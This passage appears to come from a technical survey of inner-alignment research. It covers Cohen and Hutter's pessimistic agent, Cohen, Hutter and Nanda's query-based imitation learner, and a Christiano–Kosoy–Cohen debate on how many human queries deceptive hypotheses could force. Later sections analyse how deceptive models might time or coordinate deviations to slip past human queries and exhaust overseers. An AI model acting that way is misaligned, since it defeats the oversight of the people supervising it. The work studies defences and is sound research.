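Cohen and Hutter argue that the truth's low prior weight is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor can act for a long time first and the posterior can then serve as the new prior. This mentoring period helps a great deal, but it cannot remove a deceptive hypothesis that has not yet deviated from the truth, so the prior ratio still matters. It also cannot separate the truth from its twin.

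The theorem also covers only one event at a time, so for a list of events the bounds on the probability of failure add up. It covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor causes E once and rewards continue, the twin loses all its weight and no longer deters the agent from causing E.

Cohen and Hutter prove as a corollary that the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero as β approaches 1. This offers little protection if the mentor has at least a tiny chance of taking each action. The agent also doesn't match how often the mentor takes each action. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 1/2. At every level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, by a large enough margin for an observer to tell the agent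 from the mentor.

They count this as an advantage over imitation, since the agent may outperform its mentor. They expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, many of which people miss. The argument is informal and concerns an agent far less pessimistic than the table requires. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

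### What the human has to do

| | Inverse delegative agent | Reward-observing delegative agent | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human must | Choose nearly optimally | Avoid every trap and sometimes choose an optimal action | Avoid the event in question |
| Possible environments | A countable list | A finite list, with finitely many states | A countable class that includes the twins |
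| Standard for performance | The best policy | The best policy | The mentor |
| Queries over t steps | Of order t^(2/3) | Of order t^(1/4) | Rate falls to zero, with no limit on the total |

All three agents ask the human to act rather than approve a plan. One reason, according to Cohen and Hutter, is that a mentor may be unlikely to cause a complicated disaster by accident but still fail to recognize that someone else's plan would lead to one.

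The requirement to avoid every trap can rule out doing nothing. If a gas leak could explode at any moment, waiting already risks a permanent loss, so a sane advisor must immediately do whatever best reduces the danger. Kosoy admits that this is unrealistic for humans and that it rules out using the agent against catastrophes its advisor cannot prevent. MIRI's announcement mentions a variant with weaker assumptions that can be used against such catastrophes. Cohen and Hutter can assume less about the mentor because they guarantee only that their agent will match the mentor in the long run. A careless mentor can still cause a disaster.

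Cohen and Hutter make weaker assumptions but provide no finite bounds on performance or queries. Their agent's probability of deferring goes to zero, but the theorem gives no rate, so the decline could begin arbitrarily late and the total number of deferrals can still grow without limit. Deceptive hypotheses can delay the decline, since a single model in the top set that predicts zero reward for every action forces the agent to defer. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so the rewards eventually refute any such model, but nothing limits how many deferrals come first. The following year, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda published an imitation learner that does have a finite bound on querying.

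## 2021 to 2022: an imitation learner with bounds on unlikely events

The imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as a human demonstrator. This is easier than the pessimistic agent's task because the learner only has to predict what the demonstrator would do next and doesn't have to learn how the world works. This let Cohen and colleagues prove finite error bounds, whereas earlier results for agents in general environments concerned only the distant future. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the paper in 2021, Cohen presented the work as a limit on what deceptive hypotheses could accomplish. The journal version of the paper followed in 2022.

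### Imitation in worlds that restart

The simplest way to imitate an expert, called behavioural cloning, is to record what the expert does and train a program to predict the expert's action in each situation. Its weakness is that the program's own mistakes take it into situations that the recordings don't cover. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always still braking at the next, so the program learns to repeat its last action and, once it brakes by mistake, keeps braking.

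Suppose the program errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert meets. Over T steps, the chance that it errs at least once is at most Tε, and after the first error it may err at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be of order T²ε. With an error rate of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, the upper limit is 100 mistakes. If one error did not lead to others, the expected number would be 0.1.

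Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, improved on this with an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The program acts, and the expert says what he would have done in each situation it reached. The program then trains on all the answers collected so far and acts again. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies makes few mistakes in the situations its own actions lead to. Its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is the average error of the best single policy over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

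They tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A program trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because those laps were all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. Each time it fell before then, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track.

The theory relies on such resets too. Every round starts afresh, and the theorem guarantees only that one of the trained policies is good, so accidents in earlier rounds don't violate the guarantee. The factor u also depends on whether mistakes are reversible. It is small if the expert can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if nobody can undo the action, in which case the bound is no better than the one for behavioural cloning.

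Cohen and colleagues review another result for restarting environments, in which the learner chooses when to ask for the expert's action. This reduces the number of answers it needs from order T³/ε to order T·log(T³/ε). For episodes of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the number falls from a hundred million to about 1,800, ignoring constants. The division into episodes remains in later work on choosing when to query, including *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) and *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025).

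A designer could let the imitator make its mistakes in a simulation, if an accurate one exists. Cohen and colleagues give an example where this would not work, a software company's sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might need.

Spencer and colleagues regard imitation as easy when the learner's class of policies contains the expert's (realizability), because enough recordings will then reveal the expert's policy. Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt proved in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning* (2022) that DAgger's total regret stays below a constant in this case. Cohen and colleagues also assume realizability, but their problem is harder. Their demonstrator may respond to the whole history, so no situation occurs twice, and the imitator cannot undo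 mistakes it makes while learning.

### How the imitator chooses

The imitator's hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. At every step, the imitator ranks them by posterior weight and forms a top set. A model is in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The set contains at most 1/α models, because the model ranked nth has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n models.

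For each possible action a, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to a, and it takes the action with exactly that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator queries the demonstrator, who then acts in its place:

θ = 1 − Σ min π(a),

where the sum is over actions and the minimum is over the models π in the top set. The imitator updates its weights only when the demonstrator acts, since its own actions are no evidence about the demonstrator.

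Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can go left, straight on or right. The top set contains two models, A with 70 per cent of the weight and B with 30 per cent, and B is the correct one.

| | Left | Straight on | Right | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Model B (the truth) | 50% | 10% | 40% | |
| Imitator's own choice | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Overall, counting the demonstrator's choice after a query | 65% | 13% | 22% | |

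The last row adds the demonstrator's share. A query happens 30 per cent of the time, and the demonstrator then goes left half the time, which adds 15 percentage points to the imitator's own 50. If the demonstrator is queried and goes right, A's weight falls to 37 per cent and B's rises to 63 per cent.

An ordinary Bayesian mixture would go straight on 24 per cent of the time, because A has most of the weight. The conservative imitator does so 13 per cent of the time, and the demonstrator 10 per cent. If A is a deceptive hypothesis designed to make the robot go straight on, raising its probability for that action has little effect, because the imitator uses the lower figure from B. If the demonstrator were certain to take one action and A gave all its probability to another, every action's lowest probability would be zero. The imitator would then certainly query, and the demonstrator's action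 would rule out A.

A deceptive hypothesis can still make some actions less likely. In the table, A gives a low probability to going right, which reduces the overall chance of that action from 40 to 22 per cent and makes the other two more likely. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says that the best a deceptive hypothesis could do while the truth remains in the top set is to shift probability from one thing the demonstrator might do to another that it slightly prefers.

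If the truth is in the top set, the shift can raise an action's overall probability to at most (1 + θ)·d, where d is its true probability. This is because the imitator's own probability for the action is at most d, and querying adds θ·d. In the example, 65 and 13 per cent are both exactly 1.3 times the true figures.

### Keeping the truth in view while querying less

These limits hold only while the truth is in the top set. Any model with a posterior weight above α must be in the set, because the combined weight of the models can't exceed 1. The earlier result from Ville's inequality therefore gives the second theorem of Cohen and colleagues, where w is the truth's prior weight:

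P(the truth is always in the top set) ≥ 1 − α/w.

The argument works here because the weights change only when the demonstrator acts, and the demonstrator's actions come from the true hypothesis. It requires no limit on the number or weight of the deceptive hypotheses. If the demonstrator would never take some action, the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives that action is zero, as long as the true hypothesis is in the set. The chance that the imitator ever does something the demonstrator would never do is therefore at most α/w.

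The first theorem limits querying. If |A| is the number of possible actions,

expected total of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = |A|·α^(-3)·(24/w + 12).

The expected number of steps at which the imitator is at least 50 per cent likely to query is therefore at most 8s, and the number at which it is at least 10 per cent likely to query is at most 1,000s. Querying becomes rare but need not stop. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would add up to only 2.6, but the expected number of queries after t steps would be about 2√t, which grows without limit. The theorem limits the expected number of queries in t steps to at most s^(1/3)·t^(2/3).

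The third theorem uses this limit on querying to bound the error. While the truth is in the top set, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so the gaps between its probabilities and the true ones add up to θ. The expected total of the cubed errors is therefore at most s/(1 − α/w), given that the truth never leaves the set.

### From similar actions to similar events

The fourth theorem compares everything that happens in t steps under the imitator with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted throughout. Given that the truth stays in the top set, the KL divergence between the two is at most

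s^(1/3)·t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

Each step adds at most θ to the divergence, so the bound grows like the number of queries. The bound divided by t goes to zero, but the total may keep growing, and Cohen acknowledged in the discussion that no amount of data brings it down to zero.

The theorem uses a divergence averaged over the imitator's actions, while Solomonoff-style bounds use one averaged over the true distribution. TheSolomonoff-style divergence can be small even when the imitator might do something dangerous that the demonstrator never would. Suppose the imitator takes such an action 1 per cent of the time. The divergence is only 0.01 nats when averaged over the demonstrator's actions, because the imitator still gives 99 per cent probability to what the demonstrator does, but it is infinite when averaged over the imitator's actions, because the demonstrator gives the dangerous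 action zero probability.

The fifth theorem concerns bad events directly. Let b be the probability that a bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator acted throughout, and let p be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the truth stays in the top set. Each step can make a course of events more likely by a factor of at most 1 + θ. Twenty steps with θ at 30 per cent could multiply its probability by about 190. Combining this with the limit on querying gives

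p ≤ b·exp((t²s/p)^(1/3)).

There is a p inside the exponential because the first theorem limits querying only on average. A rare event might happen exactly in those cases where querying lasts unusually long, and the rarer the event, the more unusual those cases can be. Solving for p gives the published form, with X standing for t²s/(27b):

p ≤ t²s / (ln X − 3·ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)))³.

This bound on p approaches zero as b does, but very slowly. Unlike earlier work on imitation, the theorem does not require a bound on how bad the event can be. The total risk also includes α/w, for the chance that the truth leaves the top set.

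The fifth theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. With two possible actions, two models of equal weight and α at 0.01, s is 1.2 × 10^8, and over 100 steps the theorem guarantees that p stays below 1 per cent only if b is below about 10^(-21,000). A much cruder argument gives a better bound here. θ is never more than 1, so each step multiplies the probability by at most 2, and 100 steps multiply it by at most 2^100, or about 10^30. The theorem gives the stronger bound only after about 36 billion steps, because its exponent grows with t^(2/3), while the cruder argument's exponent grows with t.

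The fourth and fifth theorems also need a condition called fairness. An environment is fair if its response to an action doesn't depend on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A demonstrator is fair if his choices don't depend on which earlier steps were queries. Both may otherwise respond to anything in the history. A client who replies differently after discovering that a program wrote the email would violate the condition, as would a demonstrator who becomes careless after too many queries. Cohen and colleagues argue that without fairness it is unclear what imitation would achieve, since copying the demonstrator's actions would not reproduce their effects. In the discussion of the announcement, one commenter warned that an action taken by an AI is a physically different event from the same action taken by a human, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

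### Why the top models converge

Most of the paper is a proof of the first theorem. The proof starts with a learner that only predicts a sequence and sees every symbol. Cohen and colleagues show that every model in the top set must come to agree with the truth in this setting.

The first result concerns a mixture of only the n heaviest models, re-ranked at each step. With n = 1 this is MAP prediction. As with MAP, the scores of the possible continuations can add up to more than the score of the sequence so far. The expected total of this excess, measured as a fraction of the sequence's score, is at most 1/w. To compute this expectation, each excess is divided by the score of its sequence x and multiplied by μ(x), where μ is the truth. The score is at least w·μ(x), so these two steps multiply the excess by at most 1/w. The excesses themselves add up to at most 1, because the group's scores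 never exceed those of the full mixture. The restricted mixture therefore has a total expected squared error of at most 6/w + 3.

The next step goes from the mixture to its members. Suppose the model in last place has 1 per cent of the group's weight. If its forecast is 50 points too high while the others are right, the group's forecast is off by only half a point. The group's accuracy therefore says something about the last model's accuracy, but only after multiplying the error by 100. In general, the multiplier is at most 1/α, or 1/α² for squared errors. There are at most 1/α models to check, which supplies the third factor of 1/α. Added together, the squared errors of all the top models come to at most

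α^(-3)·(24/w + 12).

If all the top models are close to the truth, the lowest probability any of them assigns to a symbol is also close to its true probability. The factor |A| comes from adding up the shortfalls over all the symbols.

The imitator sees what the demonstrator would do only when it queries. When the query probability θ is 10 per cent, nine out of ten steps on average provide no evidence about which model is right. A disagreement of size θ adds θ² to the squared error, but only with probability θ, so the proof bounds the sum of θ³ instead of θ². Larger disagreements make queries more likely, which prevents the imitator from remaining ignorant.

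### A travel agency with three clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency. An employee chooses restaurants for three clients by answering yes or no on each of four features: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and Instagram appeal. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With twelve such probabilities to learn, the imitator has 3^12, or 531,441, models of the employee. At each step, one client asks for a recommendation with probability 1/4 and each of the other two with probability 1/16. Otherwise nobody asks, and every model predicts that the employee does nothing.

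A client leaves if the recommendations become more than 100 times as probable under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after a single recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

With α at 10^(-14), the imitator needed 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client left in any run. The clients make about 12,300 requests on average in that many steps, so the employee handled roughly 4 per cent of them.

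The imitator becomes independent slowly. At step 1,000 of one run, the model with the most weight assigned a probability of 22 per cent to one answer for the second client. Another model, with about a four-millionth of that weight, assigned the same answer 11 per cent, and the imitator used the lower figure. Based on the weights listed for that step, the imitator would still have passed on about 63 per cent of this client's requests.

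If all the models start with equal weight, the chance that the truth ever leaves the top set is at most α/w, or about one in 190 million. The limit on querying is far less informative:

s = 17 × 10^42 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^50.

The 17 possible actions are the 16 combinations of features plus doing nothing. The total of θ is the expected number of queries, and the total of θ³ can't exceed it, so the total of θ³ was probably below 500 in these runs. The theorem's limit is at least 10^47 times too high. It would allow a query at every step for more than 10^50 steps. A less cautious α, one hundredth of the prior weight, would reduce the limit to about 3 × 10^31.

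The experiment shows that the rule can work with few queries, at least when the models are simple. It doesn't test the rule against deception. The employee's tastes never change in any of the half-million models, so no model can predict well for a while and then deviate.

### What the guarantees cost

Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The model class must contain the truth (realizability), and somebody must choose α well. They accept that realizability is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They think it plausible, but do not prove, that if the closest model would rarely cause some bad event, the imitator would rarely cause it either. Cohen adds in the announcement that imitation avoids one common obstacle to realizability. An agent that models the whole world has to model the computer it runs on, whereas an imitator can be larger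 than the demonstrator it models.

They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the truth's prior weight, but nobody knows that weight in advance, and they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. If α is too high, the truth may drop out of the top set. Deceptive hypotheses that all give the same false prediction could then determine the learner's action without causing a query. Dividing α by ten reduces the bound on that risk tenfold but raises the limit on querying a thousandfold.

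Because α must be below w, the factor α^(-3)/w makes the limit on querying grow at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. The table uses the earlier example, in which the truth has prior weight 2^(-120) and a deceptive hypothesis has 2^(-100). It assumes two possible actions and an α of one hundredth of the truth's weight.

| Starting point | Truth's weight | Limit on the total of θ³ |
|---|---|---|
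| No data | 2^(-120) | 1.5 × 10^152 |
| After long training by the demonstrator, with the deceptive hypothesis intact | about 2^(-20) | 6 × 10^31 |
| After the same training, with no deceptive hypothesis | nearly 1 | 7 × 10^7 |

Cohen and colleagues recommend a training period like the one for the pessimistic agent. How much it helps depends on the models. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the true model's weight. Training works badly if one model's predictions differ from the true model's at the first step, another's at the second, and so on, because each step then removes only one model. If a deceptive hypothesis starts making wrong predictions only after the training period, the bound is too weak to be useful, even with a prior ratio of a million.

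The imitator is at least computable in principle if its models are linear-time programs weighted by their length, though running it would take an impractical amount of computation. It almost never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes it as the only agent that asks for help under uncertainty for which anyone has proved this.

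The bounds may be looser than necessary. Cohen and colleagues reached them by a roundabout proof and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved. In his announcement, Cohen said he thought much tighter bounds were possible and asked for help finding them. Paul Christiano replied with an example in which any safe learner would need a number of queries proportional to 1/w.

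## 2021: how many queries deceptive hypotheses could force

A mixture's error bound grows with the logarithm of one over the truth's prior weight. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether the number of queries could grow as slowly for a learner that must also avoid catastrophes. The example he gave there suggests that it can't.

### A disagreement at every decision

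A learner might have N equally weighted hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator, one of them true, and face N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. At one of these decisions, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, but the learner doesn't know in advance which decision it will be. At each of the others, only one false hypothesis is wrong, a different one each time.

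| Decision | Truth | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | right | right | right | wrong |

Every row splits the hypotheses four to one, and the learner can't tell which side is right. If it follows the majority, it will be right on the first two decisions and cause a catastrophe on the third. Christiano saw no alternative to querying every time.

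Cohen pointed out that the decisions don't stay exactly alike, because each answer eliminates the hypotheses that were wrong, but he accepted the conclusion. In the table, the first two answers eliminate A and B, and the third eliminates C and D, after which the learner can stop querying. With a million hypotheses and the catastrophic decision at a random position, the learner makes about half a million queries on average, and 999,999 if that decision comes last. Accepting some risk saves few queries, because a learner that tolerates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe could follow the majority at only 10,000 of the million decisions and would have to query at the rest until the catastrophic one had passed.

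The KWIK learner has the same limit of N − 1, and each hypothesis here has a weight of 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to one over the truth's prior weight. Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human demonstrator probably has a prior weight below 2^(-10^14). Its shortest description would then take more than a hundred trillion bits (12.5 terabytes), and one over its weight would have more than 30 trillion digits. Cohen agreed that his algorithm could do no better than this scaling in the worst case, and that the limit he had proved was worse.

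But he thought the example was unrealistic as a model of the whole learning process. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph written by the demonstrator, he would expect at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. If each observation eliminates a large share of the rivals, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals. Recordings of the demonstrator can also provide many of these observations without any queries.

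Recordings can't eliminate a deceptive hypothesis that hasn't yet deviated. If nearly all the remaining weight is on such hypotheses, the truth's posterior weight is about one over the ratio of their prior weight to the truth's. In that case, Cohen expected the number of further queries to grow in proportion to that ratio. Christiano wanted a theorem about this transition, since any guarantee would depend on it. Cohen agreed, but suspected that formalizing the claim might just mean restating it in symbols and calling it an assumption.

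### Kosoy's algorithm

Kosoy replied with a sketch of an algorithm that separates deceptive hypotheses from those that are merely wrong. There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and all hypotheses are deterministic. The designer knows two numbers: δ, a lower limit on the truth's prior weight, and ε, an upper limit on the total prior weight of deceptive hypotheses. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. At each step it considers the hypotheses that no answer has contradicted. It adds up the prior weights of those that predict 0 to get p0, and of those that predict 1 to get p1. It then follows three rules:

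- If p0 is greater than p1 + ε, or p1 is zero, it outputs 0.
- If p1 is greater than p0 + ε, or p0 is zero, it outputs 1.
- Otherwise it queries.

Cohen explained that this should be safe because deceptive hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so they can't create a lead larger than ε on their own. If 0 leads by more than ε, it would still lead without them. The learner therefore does what a majority rule would do if the prior contained no deceptive hypotheses. The truth is among the remaining hypotheses, so if they are unanimous, the answer is right.

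To count the queries, let p be the total weight of the remaining hypotheses. The learner queries only when the two sides differ by at most ε, so the larger side has a weight of at most (p + ε)/2. Whichever side turns out to be wrong, at most this much weight survives, so each query at least halves the excess of p over ε. After log2(1/δ) queries, the excess is at most δ and p is at most ε + δ. From then on, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ. The truth, which also has at least that much, always survives, so at most ε/δ more queries can occur. The total is at most about

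log2(1/δ) + ε/δ.

Kosoy gives the same result, up to constant factors, as log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Suppose a million hypotheses have equal weight and a thousand of them are deceptive. Then δ is one in a million and ε is one in a thousand, so the learner makes at most about 1,020 queries, compared with up to 999,999 for the KWIK learner. In Christiano's example every false hypothesis is deceptive, so ε/δ is N − 1 and the algorithm saves no queries.

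### What the algorithm assumes

The guarantee rests on four assumptions about safety:

- The truth's prior weight is at least δ, and the designer knows δ.
- The total prior weight of deceptive hypotheses is at most ε, and the designer knows ε.
- Any predictor that uses part of the prior and excludes all deceptive hypotheses is safe.
- When some action would be safe, querying instead of taking it is safe too.

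Kosoy acknowledged that δ and ε are hard to determine but expected any method to need parameters of this kind. If the designer sets ε too low, deceptive hypotheses can win a majority by deviating together, while a value that is too high makes the learner query more often than it needs to.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption about predictors without deceptive hypotheses. The truth can be in the minority among the honest hypotheses, so the learner can still act wrongly without querying, and such errors are harmless only by assumption. Elsewhere in the discussion, Kosoy called a similar assumption cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis. For example, it may be safe to open either door of an airlock but not both. She would rather assume that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description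 of the demonstrator.

Christiano questioned whether waiting for an answer is always safe. If many AI systems use the same method, they might all stop to ask at once. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organize the world, instead of controlling trillions of robots through queries to humans.

She also noted that querying can't prevent an attack through the physical side effects of running a hypothesis, because such an attack doesn't depend on what the hypothesis predicts. The best solution she knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

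### A budget in working hours

Christiano agreed that Kosoy had settled the number of queries for deterministic humans. For stochastic humans, he expected a limit of order ε²/δ², because a deceptive hypothesis could then make small shifts in probability instead of false predictions. He didn't derive this figure, but the square is plausible because the number of tosses needed to tell two nearly identical coins apart grows with the inverse square of the difference in their biases. Kosoy thought that extending her proof to stochastic hypotheses was mostly a technical matter. Cohen was less sure, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does.

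The table assumes that a person answers one query a minute and works 2,000 hours a year. It leaves out the logarithmic term and constant factors.

| Prior ratio (ε/δ) | Queries, deterministic | Working time | Queries, stochastic (conjecture) | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 1.05 million | 8.7 years |
| 2^30 | 1.07 billion | 8,900 years | 1.2 × 10^18 | 9.6 × 10^12 years |
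| 2^100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^25 years | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.3 × 10^55 years |

A thousand people could answer about 1.2 billion queries in ten years, so a large organization could barely handle a ratio of 2^30 in the deterministic case. If Christiano's conjecture is right, the same staff could handle only about 2^15 in the stochastic case. At 2^100, the learner would never become independent. A system that makes one decision per second makes about three billion in a century, so even a ratio of 2^32 could force a query at every decision.

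The conjecture would still be a big improvement on what anyone had proved. For a prior ratio of 2^20, it gives about 10^12 queries. Cohen and colleagues proved a limit of about 6 × 10^31 for their learner in the comparable case from the previous section, and that limit applies only to the sum of the cubed query probabilities.

Kosoy's learner also needs more computing time, because it has to compute the predictions of all the remaining hypotheses, whereas Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run just one hypothesis most of the time. Christiano estimated that this multiplies the computation for each decision by about ε/δ. At a ratio of 2^30, every decision would require running about a billion models.

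A stricter safety target would probably require more queries too. Christiano asked what it would take to keep the risk of catastrophe within, for example, 1 per cent of the demonstrator's own, and guessed that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to one over that margin. He was thinking of a scheme in which many imitations of a person work on parts of one problem, so small increases in risk could compound. If each of a thousand imitations multiplied the risk by 1.01, the total risk would be about 21,000 times higher. Cohen thought his method could meet such a target but hadn't proved it. His closest bound allowed a factor of about 40 and also depended on the truth's prior weight. He was 75 per cent confident that this was a weakness of the proof and not of the algorithm.

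### Which description is shorter?

Whether any of this is practical depends on the prior ratio. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, and believed that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did too. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model has the shorter description, which would make the ratio less than one.

Cohen reasoned that the part of a deceptive model that computes the truth should be shorter on its own than the whole model, an objection he also raised against Christiano's 2016 argument. Christiano replied that this can be false even without deception. A detailed simulation of a person may be longer than a program that generates it, because descriptions of humans can be compressed.

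Cohen could answer that an honest model may use the same compression. Christiano saw whether it can as the central question and spent most of his own research time on it. If the answer were yes, using the shortest model would be enough, and inner alignment would need no further solution. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case he was wrong. Christiano thought the view clearly failed for unlimited programs, where agents in a universe with simple laws can win, and probably failed for smaller models too, though he wanted someone to study that case more seriously.

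Christiano also argued that, for models that take a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more than an effective deceptive one, a difference of one part in ten billion. A difference of 0.01 per cent would be 100 million bits. The two description lengths might be much closer if a model's skills were separate from its values, because an honest model and a deceptive one could then share nearly all their bits.

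This makes a ratio close to one look like a coincidence, but it doesn't determine which model is shorter. If the honest model were 100 million bits shorter, deceptive ones would have almost no influence. The size argument therefore needs support from arguments about how agents could find shorter descriptions than we can.

Cohen then noticed that a high ratio doesn't by itself force many queries. If one deceptive hypothesis has n times the truth's weight, a single query can stop its deviation. Christiano replied that if one deceptive model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there must be about 2^100 deceptive models no longer than the intended one, because you can add any 100 bits to the short one. If the extra bits did nothing, all these copies would deviate together and one query would eliminate them. But he added that the bits could, for example, specify when to deviate. Thirty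 bits are enough to give each of a billion decisions its own deceptive hypothesis.

### A claim withdrawn and a different prior

In the same discussion, Kosoy at first argued that a very high ratio would leave us with worse problems than AI. She reasoned that the ratio should be large only if the laws of our universe become much shorter to describe as part of a deceptive simulation. In that case, she argued, we are almost certainly inside such a simulation, and it would probably end once the part relevant to the attack was over.

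Christiano didn't accept that we should believe a hypothesis about reality because its program is short. The simplest algorithm that predicts well on a particular computer might reason about which aspects of the world are important and attend to those, but that wouldn't convince him that the world itself works this way. He also thought attackers could exploit differences between the prior we write down and what we believe. Kosoy defended her position by arguing that greater compression means greater explanatory power, but *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* now includes a note from her saying that she was wrong.

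She also proposed a separate prior for the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the universe our data come from. The physics would come from Solomonoff's prior. The bridge rule would be a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Its prior would pick the number of states from a distribution that often gives large values, then fill in the machine's rules at random.

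Bridge rules may be longer than physical laws but faster to compute. Kosoy expected that if every hypothesis had a large allowance for bridge rules, agents running simulations would no longer gain an advantage by shortening those rules. The new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor, but so does a prior that gives the agents their advantage.

Christiano worried about a giant universe that performs every possible computation, with the bridge rule picking out the useful one. Kosoy answered that moving a long program into the bridge rule makes a hypothesis much less likely. A random machine with m states contains a particular smaller machine of n states with a probability of only about m^(-n). If m is 1,000 and n is 20, this is 10^(-60), a penalty of about 200 bits. An honest bridge rule that needs many specific states also becomes less likely, and Kosoy didn't calculate how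 much the honest hypothesis would gain overall. She hoped to turn the proposal into a theorem.

Christiano was wary of trying to write down the right prior. Attackers could do better than we do at choosing a programming language as well as bridge rules, and he feared that any remaining gap could be enough for them to succeed. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless. If our prior favours a certain type of universe, it also favours attackers from such universes, who share the bias and so mostly try to influence universes like their own. Christiano preferred to make the learner as good at reasoning as any attacker inside its hypotheses. If attackers noticed that only certain decisions were worth simulating, the learner would notice it too and adjust its beliefs.

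### Would deceptive hypotheses take turns?

Deceptive hypotheses can force ε/δ queries only if they deviate at different times, and Cohen argued that they would have little reason to do so. Some moments offer much more influence than others, so many hypotheses would deviate at the same moment, and a single query could then eliminate all of those hypotheses. Spreading out would exhaust the humans' patience, which would help the deceptive hypotheses that remained, but not those that had deviated early and lost their weight. Cohen compared exhausting the humans' patience to a public good, which everyone wants but nobody has an incentive to provide.

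Christiano replied that crowding would make the popular moments less attractive. If the chance of discovery is 99.99 per cent at the best moment and much lower at a slightly worse one, a competent deceptive hypothesis should choose the worse one. Cohen mentioned firms that compete until nobody makes a profit. Christiano answered that a firm can sell in another country, so it would run out of better options only if profits disappeared everywhere.

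He added a rough calculation. Suppose the humans will answer only a billion queries, there are two billion deceptive hypotheses, and the humans lose whatever these hypotheses gain. The learner must then query with a probability of at most one half at some of the two billion best moments for a deviation. A competent deceptive hypothesis could deviate at one of these moments, so the expected loss is at least half the harm that a deviation could do at the two-billionth-best moment.

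Cohen objected that the learner doesn't choose its billion moments in advance, because a deviation creates the disagreement that triggers a query. While the truth remains in the top set, a deceptive hypothesis can do little except delay its deviation in case the operators get tired of answering queries and raise α.

Each argument is right under a different policy for answering queries. If the humans answer every query, a blatant deviation fails whenever it comes, but answering takes up the humans' time. If they stop after a billion answers, the learner has to act despite some disagreements, and Christiano's calculation applies. Cohen preferred to limit the percentage of steps that lead to a query rather than the total number of queries. By that standard, a million deviations spread over a century of one decision per second would be acceptable, since they would cause queries at only about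 0.03 per cent of steps.

Hubinger asked why deceptive models couldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that they act once, have no causal contact with one another, and can't exclude a third model from the benefits when two of them cooperate. Hubinger pointed out that the hypotheses also include models designed to cooperate. Cohen agreed but expected them to take extra bits to describe, which would reduce their weight. Another commenter suggested that models might cooperate because their goals overlap. A model with almost no chance of taking control itself might prefer another deceptive model to succeed. Cohen thought this possible but rare, since most such models would see little value in a world shaped by a randomly chosen rival.

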